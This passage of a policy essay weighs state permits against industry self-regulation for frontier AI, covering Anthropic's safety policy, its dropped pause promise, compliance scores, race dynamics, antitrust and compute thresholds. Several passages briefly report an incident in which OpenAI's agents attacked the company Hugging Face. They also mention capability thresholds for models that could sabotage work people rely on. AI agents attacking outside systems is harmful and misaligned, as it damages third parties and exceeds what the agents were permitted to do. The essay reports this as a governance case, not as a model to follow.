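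This objection is serious when applied to detailed rules written in advance, but weaker against a power to ask questions, because the developer has to supply most of the answers. Judges decide medical negligence cases without being surgeons, using records, expert witnesses and cross-examination. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that only a few companies build frontier models, so the state can follow their work without a massive increase in its capacity.

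The state would still need some people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and hiring them is expensive. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and predicts that outside evaluators on a fifth of their colleagues' pay would eventually apply to join the company. Karpf makes this argument against private evaluators, but it applies equally to civil servants.

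Governments can also escape accountability, and they have police and armies. Amodei worries about automated drones that would carry out unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely be "fully entrusted" with AI. According to Wheatley, Altman fears that people frightened of AI will want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave control of it in very few hands. Pettit's definition of domination covers any official or executive who can act at will. The worry is real, since the US government already intervenes in releases without a permit law.

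The usual reply is that officials work under constraints that company founders do not. Abiri lists what is expected of a government agency under administrative law, including reasons for its decisions, public participation and court review. Voters can also remove the politicians in charge. Nobody outside Anthropic has similar power over the holders of its Class F share.

This reply depends on working courts and elections. If an agency works in secret or ignores judges, giving it power over developers moves the problem from one unaccountable group to another. The argument therefore supports letting the state question and punish developers only where the state must explain its own decisions and can lose in court. In a dictatorship, the same power would give the rulers more control over AI, and the people exposed to the risks would still get no account from anyone.

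### From accountability to prior permission

With that condition, the argument supports giving the state power to question developers, judge their actions and punish them. OpenAI, for example, would not have needed anyone's permission to train the agents, but after the incident officials could have demanded to know why the company took so long to notice, published their findings and imposed a fine.

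People who object to unelected executives deciding AI's future want different things from the state. Amodei wants it to be able to block or reverse a release, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who also object to leaving the future to a few companies, have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Altman also wants the public in control, but he thinks heavier regulation would give up too much liberty.

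To get from accountability to a permit, a legislator has to accept several further premises:

- Some harms would be too large or too permanent for any later penalty to answer for.
- Officials could recognize enough of the dangerous cases beforehand without blocking too many safe ones.
- Inspections and orders to stop would come too late.
- The state could hold a power of refusal without using it to reward friends and punish enemies.

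The case for requiring a permit for training, rather than release, also depends on the claim that a model can pose a serious danger before release, for example if a foreign state stole it.

The claim about permanent harm has the most support, since no payment could make up for an engineered pandemic. The claim about recognizing danger is much harder to defend, because officials who refuse a permit have to predict what will go wrong, which even the developer's own staff may not be able to do.

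Basing permit decisions on predictions also makes favoritism easier to hide. A court can check whether a developer did what it was fined for, but an official can refuse a permit over something that might happen. An official who wants to hurt a company can usually find a frightening possibility to cite, and a judge will have trouble establishing that the official didn't believe in it.

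## What companies have done under their own safety commitments

Under self-regulation, no official has the power to refuse a permit, so none can misuse it. The people who know the models best also choose the tests, and they can correct a bad rule within weeks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists corrections made to it over time. Anthropic at first required a full safety assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Testing that often left staff too little time to improve the tests, so in October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months. If a statute had set the interval, Congress would have had to amend it. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July 8.

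A published promise also puts a company's reputation at stake, because customers, journalists and staff can hold it to that promise. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the February rewrite that the policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in 2023, and California and New York later passed laws that require developers to publish such a framework.

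### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer promises to add certain protections if tests show that a model has passed a capability threshold.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promised protections that include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material) and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic calls this package AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and first put it into use in May 2025.

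The hard part is testing whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. In doubtful cases, the company has applied the protections anyway.

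Since February, the policy has separated what Anthropic promises regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do:

| If models can... | Anthropic promises to... | Every developer should show that... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | Individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
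| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers | The same is true of well-funded teams |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on them to do | Publish an account of the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | The models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate AI research | Pursue security projects, log critical development work and publish reports for outside review | Even teams backed by leading states, or the company's own insiders, are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |

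Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose any changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't need approval from a government or outside examiner. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

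### How well companies kept their promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

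The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise and still scored badly. Companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. High scores can also mislead. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them market those models. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce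 them.

Another commitment was to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight companies scored zero on it. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the low scores, because such a program works only if outsiders know about it. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so nobody can say how much they changed what companies did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set. A year after the deadline, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, counted 12 companies with frameworks. At least four of the signatories therefore had none, although writing a framework is easier than holding back a model.

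The Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades companies on a wider range of questions. For the December 2025 edition of its index, a panel of academics and governance experts read public documents and survey answers from five companies, according to Fortune (2025). Each of the eight companies graded got a D or an F for "existential safety", which includes having a plan to control superintelligence.

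No company did well in the next edition either. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ and a score of 2.66, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

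These grades are the judgments of a panel chosen by a group that wants stricter rules, so they are weaker evidence than the White House scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is the panel's most useful finding, and it is easier to check than the grades because readers can compare it with the companies' own documents.

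### Promises to pause

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta later said it would "stop development" in such a case, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development".

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to the 2023 version, which let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

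In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause promise altogether. Its main reason was that if careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that the federal government had done little, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old promise. It gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger a pause.

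Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but decided that an honest retreat was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They point out that the company kept all its existing protections, but think a real pause could have shown governments that the danger was serious. They argue that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release would get much less attention than a pause.

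Anthropic now promises to delay only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and only in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

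Neither condition is likely to be met often. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. To meet the second condition, Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals' security, and those rivals have good reason to hide it.

Companies have sometimes slowed down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So Sanders's office went too far when it said in September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. Anthropic also made temporary changes to its pace around that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that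 these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

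This is good evidence for self-regulation. No law required the delay, and Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause nine months earlier. At the time, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators, Semafor reported. Anthropic later slowed down on its own, at least briefly. Investors didn't seem to mind, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

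Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low largely because research continues during the delay, so when the run starts in January, Anthropic can use any better methods its researchers have found since November.

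The forecasters' model involves a lot of guesswork, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be under a month. They want a much longer slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable.

But the estimate measures only one benefit of the delay. Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment when it trained this particular model, and it gains the full six weeks for that purpose. The public can't easily judge whether Anthropic uses the time well, because the company sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

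Amodei also announced an experiment that could matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words.

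### Why careful companies still race

Suppose that two developers compete for $20 billion in profit. If they move at the same speed, they get half each. If one goes ahead while the other waits to finish its safety work, the first gets $16 billion and the second gets $4 billion. Each developer that goes ahead also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, at an expected cost of $3 billion to each company.

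| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: $10 billion; B: $10 billion | A: $1 billion; B: $13 billion |
| **A goes ahead** | A: $13 billion; B: $1 billion | A: $4 billion; B: $4 billion |

Whatever B does, A makes $3 billion more by going ahead, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go ahead and make $4 billion each, although each would have made $10 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

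A company that promises to wait while its rival goes ahead gives up $3 billion and leaves the rival $9 billion better off. A fine of more than $3 billion for going ahead would make waiting the better choice for both. The table leaves out harm to everyone else.

The result depends on how much harm the companies expect. Going ahead is worth an extra $6 billion in market share, so both would wait without any law or agreement if each expected its own haste to cost it $7 billion instead of $3 billion. A company that blames competition for its haste while warning of catastrophe needs to explain why the catastrophe wouldn't hurt it more than losing customers.

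Anthropic responds that its presence at the frontier makes AI safer overall, because it does safety research and sets an example that others follow. In the table, by contrast, every developer that goes ahead adds to the danger. Amodei concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefits don't justify this acceleration, since Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low and a company can set a good example from second place.

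Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it complains about. That makes the race a less convincing excuse, although a long pause would erase a lead of a few months.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In the example, each developer would gain $6 billion if both agreed to wait, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint delay can look like a plan to limit what customers can buy. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money can collect three times their losses.

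A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is unsafe.

In his September essay, Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI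 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives publicly favoring the same policy does not obviously amount to one. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements. Altman is probably right about exchanging safety research, and Amodei is right to worry about joint limits on speed.

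The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Under an exemption, companies could use safety meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. A law that made every developer wait would mostly avoid this problem, because companies could obey it without agreeing with each other on anything.

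### Bad faith and competition

Competition and the difficulty of testing for dangerous capabilities explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause better than antitrust law does, since a company can slow down alone without breaking that law. If Anthropic had been pretending to care about safety, it would have had little reason to publish its retreat with a list of the commitments it could no longer make, or to delay a training run later. But in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, dismisses the company's call for a coordinated slowdown as not genuine.

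The way Anthropic let people understand its original promise looks most like bad faith. Many took it to be binding, although a footnote contained the exception. Williams and Freund say the company gave that impression and failed to correct it.

In May 2025, the month it first used the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That is plausible, but a company that had found the standard too hard to meet in time would say the same thing.

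Competition is a poor excuse for the failures that companies could have avoided cheaply. Any of the White House signatories could have paid outsiders to report flaws without losing its place in the market. Neglect and vague wording probably explain most of those low scores.

A rule that applied to every developer would deal with the pressure from competitors, but a company could still break it secretly. To catch that, the state would need people who could see the company's records and test its models.

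## Which training runs would need a permit and how the state would know of them

A permit law has to specify which training runs it covers. Most laws and proposals set a threshold for the amount of computation, so whether a run needs a permit can depend on which computation is counted.

### Calculating the size of a run

The usual rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Predicting the next token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction goes into the formula.

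Take an illustrative model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text. That is about twice as much text as leading models used in January 2025, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The run takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 10 percent below a threshold of 10^26. Now suppose that the developer spends another 20 percent, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^26. If the law counts only the original run, the developer needs no permit. If the law counts all training, it does.

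Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would settle this case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", so the model in the example is a frontier model. The bill does not require permits, but a permit law could borrow the definition.

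Such a law would also have to say when the developer must apply. The example run crosses the threshold a little over halfway through reinforcement learning, when the developer has already done more than 90 percent of the training. A training permit therefore makes sense only if the requirement depends on the total amount of training planned.

The same definition could cover a company that did little of the training. Suppose the first developer posts the weights after the original run, and another company downloads them and does the reinforcement learning. On a plain reading of the bill, the first developer's model is not a frontier model but the second company's is, even though the second company used only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP itself.

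Legislators could once ignore later training because it took only about 1 percent of the total. By 2025, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They list other computation that a law might or might not count:

- generating artificial text for the model to learn from
- repeating work after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy
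- trying a training technique that turns out not to help
- training that continues while customers use the model
- the work of an older AI model that helped design the new one

Developers already have to decide what counts as training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of AI models, calculates it with a formula from the European Union's guidelines that multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that maximum they achieved. The total includes 32 additional chips that ran another model to grade the answers during reinforcement learning. A less scrupulous developer could leave those chips out by arguing that grading isn't training.

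The last number in the formula also leaves room for error. If the chips in the example averaged 40 percent of their maximum speed, the run used 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, but a developer that put the average at 37 percent would report 9.99 × 10^25 and need no permit. The mistake could be honest, since companies do not necessarily keep track of the exact amount of compute, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. Legislators could require developers to report any run above, say, half the threshold, so that officials could check the close cases themselves.

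### Thresholds on the model

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as having "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, but it doesn't require a permit. Developers may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model in this category on its own initiative, including a dangerous model below the threshold.

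Any fixed threshold goes out of date for two reasons. Chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford a run of a given size, including companies far behind the frontier. Algorithms also improve, so a developer can reach a given level of capability with less computation. If, for illustration, the computation needed halved every year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 1.35 × 10^25 in three years. That last figure is well below the American threshold but still above the European one.

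Whether officials should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a rising threshold that covers only the few companies able to do frontier runs, and expects each company to do only one or two such runs a year. This makes sense if the state mainly wants to watch the newest models, whose dangers nobody yet understands. But if it wants to keep anyone from building a model that can help make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

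Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but they could only raise it. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold. This would be a serious flaw in a permit law. By contrast, the European Commission can update its threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes.

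A low threshold also has critics. In October 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that set the threshold at 10^25, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point about the threshold. Caputo noted in early 2025 that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, was already over the European threshold. Safety advocates attacked the same draft bill for being too weak, as Hashim reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

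One remedy is to add a minimum cost. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computation to train. The model in the example would take about 75 million chip-hours on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs $150 million, so the bill would have covered it. If the price fell below $1.33, the bill would not cover an identical run, although the model would be just as capable. A minimum cost therefore spares small companies but weakens the law every year as computation gets cheaper.

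Computation after training is a harder problem. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a question before answering. It did better on many tasks when it worked for longer. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, and note that other frontier companies soon copied the approach.

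In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning longer or trying a problem many times. None of the European, American and British thresholds that Ansari compares counts the computation used to run a finished model, which developers call inference. The thresholds also don't account for how many copies of a model work together, although the incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved more than a thousand agents.

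A threshold may also miss a small model that learned from a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways developers can get comparable capabilities with much less computation. The European guidelines partly address this problem by counting the computation that went into the original model when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose.

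*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference computation, with a weight for each. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in inference would raise the measure as much as a tenfold increase in training. This is probably a better guide to what a model can do than training computation alone, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to apply for a training permit, because nobody knows before training how long customers will let the model work on their problems. A state could use the measure for release permits, or limit how much computation customers may use on a single task.

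### Thresholds on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating companies instead of models. In their illustrative wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. Officials can read that figure in a company's accounts, and it doesn't change when someone invents a new training method.

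They compare AI developers to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after producing it, so it makes sense for the state to approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's carelessness can quickly make a safe financial product risky, and American law often regulates financial institutions as a whole. An AI developer can also create danger without training a large model, for example by letting a foreign state steal an important algorithm or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff.

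The FRONTIER Act covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company's size then determines its duties, which are heaviest for "very large" developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would also base its rules on both the model and the company. It has a lower computation threshold but would exempt companies that neither earn nor spend much on AI.

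| Proposal | Training computation | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years |
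| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |

The choice between "and" and "or" affects which developers are covered. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion of investors' money over three years and had nothing to sell yet would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because it would have no revenue. It could train the most capable model in the world without having to register or hire an outside auditor. Anthropic's version would cover the laboratory because it spends $2 billion a year.

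Companies might also try to stay under the limits by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognize this as evasion, as they do in banking and labor law. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

A test that covers only the largest companies misses dangerous models from small developers, and it will miss more of them as algorithms improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that such a test would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They have no good answer for that situation, though they think the largest companies would still need special attention.

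The test can also cover companies it shouldn't. A company might spend $1 billion on a general-purpose model that turns out to be mediocre and harmless. Covering that company would do little harm under a law that requires only disclosure, but it would do more if the company had to wait for a permit.

The main problem with using a pure company test in a permit law is that it doesn't identify any particular run. Large developers do many small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more than about 10^21 FLOP to develop, which is a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. Nobody would want a permit office to read an application for each experiment of that size.

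Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on what they have found in their models and disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. A state could require a permit for such decisions. But then the developer would decide which of its plans were important enough to need one, so the state would probably want a computation threshold as well.

### Thresholds on tested capability

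Requiring a permit for any model that can do something dangerous would be more direct. The rule would cover an efficient model like o1-mini if testing showed it had a dangerous capability, however little computation its training took, and would exempt a large model that had none. Anthropic's framework accepts that governments may eventually need a capability threshold, because the computation required to train a dangerous model may fall.

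A capability threshold can work for a release permit, but a training permit must be decided before there is a model to test, so it would have to rely on a forecast or on the developer's previous model. The state could, for instance, require a permit for a developer's next run if its last model showed dangerous capabilities in testing, though this rule would miss a newcomer's first model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might be reasonable to trigger regulation in roughly this way, but they urge caution because experts still disagree about which test results should worry anyone.

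Developers might respond by not looking very hard for dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund saw the same problem in Anthropic's old promise to pause. The state would have to choose the tests and make every large developer run them, so it would still have to decide which developers count as large.

The tests can cover too many models. A threshold based on the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models already pass might apply to nearly every new frontier model, whether or not it is dangerous.

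A relative standard has different problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Many models meet this definition when progress is fast, because last year's best is far below this year's, but very few do when progress is slow, even if today's models are more dangerous than any before them. A specialized biology model might also fall outside the definition because it does badly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could cover any model that meets at least one of several thresholds, and let technically skilled officials grant quick exemptions.

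Planned computation is still the best starting point for deciding which training runs need a permit, because a developer knows it before the run begins. The count should include all later training, and officials should be able to lower the threshold and to extend the requirement to a particular model or developer. A minimum company size would exempt small firms, but a firm should lose its exemption if tests show that one of its models is dangerous.

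### How officials would learn of a run

A developer needs 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. With 10,000 of these chips, the same run would take more than nine months.

The simplest way for the state to learn of a training run is from the developer. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Under the guidelines, developers should know this at the planning stage, because they have to reserve chips for a large run well in advance. Most large companies would probably comply, since they have a lot to lose from breaking the law openly. Self-reporting is weakest when a developer can calculate a total just below the threshold, whether honestly or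 because it is convenient.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a large developer to register, by filing a statement and paying a fee, before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Registration would differ from a permit because the bill doesn't give officials any power to refuse a proper filing. The statement would give the company's name, its addresses, its main owners and someone to contact. It would not have to describe any training run, so officials would know who was training frontier models but not what they were training or when.

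New developers would also have 90 days to register after they first qualified as large. If a company qualified by starting its first frontier run, a 29-day run would end two months before the registration was due. A permit law could close this gap by requiring registration before the run.

None of this is law yet. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

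Cloud companies could confirm what developers report. Ansari describes proposals by Egan, Heim and others to make these companies identify their customers, as banks do, and keep records that officials can check. A customer who rents 100,000 chips for a month is easy to notice. This works less well for inference, because a cloud company would have to interpret huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring them would intrude on users' privacy.

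Some developers, however, own their data centers, so there may be no outside company with records to check. President Biden's 2023 order dealt with this by requiring owners to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. If each chip in the example has a maximum of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of it, the cluster is exactly at that threshold.

Officials could also track chip sales. Only a few companies, such as TSMC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips, so sales records could show who has enough for a frontier run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that developers should get the latest chips only if they accept oversight. Sales records become less useful once owners rent out or resell their chips, though Scher thinks intelligence agencies might find evidence of rentals in financial data.

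Electricity use is another clue. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. A utility would know about a customer of that size, but its meter can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference took about four times as much computation as training, so a busy data center may not be training anything.

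To find out, officials would need to go inside or see the company's records. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check for forbidden AI research under an international ban on superintelligence. A permit office would not need most of them, since the research would still be legal. But it could copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector at an AI company could compare the chips' activity logs with the run the developer described. Scher also suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would still have to check that the company gave it the right code.

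*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may become able to spread training across many sites, which would make it harder to find by watching large clusters.

Employees would still know about such a run, and the state could pay them to report it. Scher models this on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards might be the best protection against a company that reports some of its runs and hides others. But they depend on people working on the hidden runs, and Scher expects AI systems to eventually do much or even all of the research.

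## How a permit application would be reviewed and decided

Suppose the developer in the earlier example honestly reports its plan to train a model with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which will take 100,000 chips about a month. Officials have to decide whether the run may start and, once the model is trained, who may use it.

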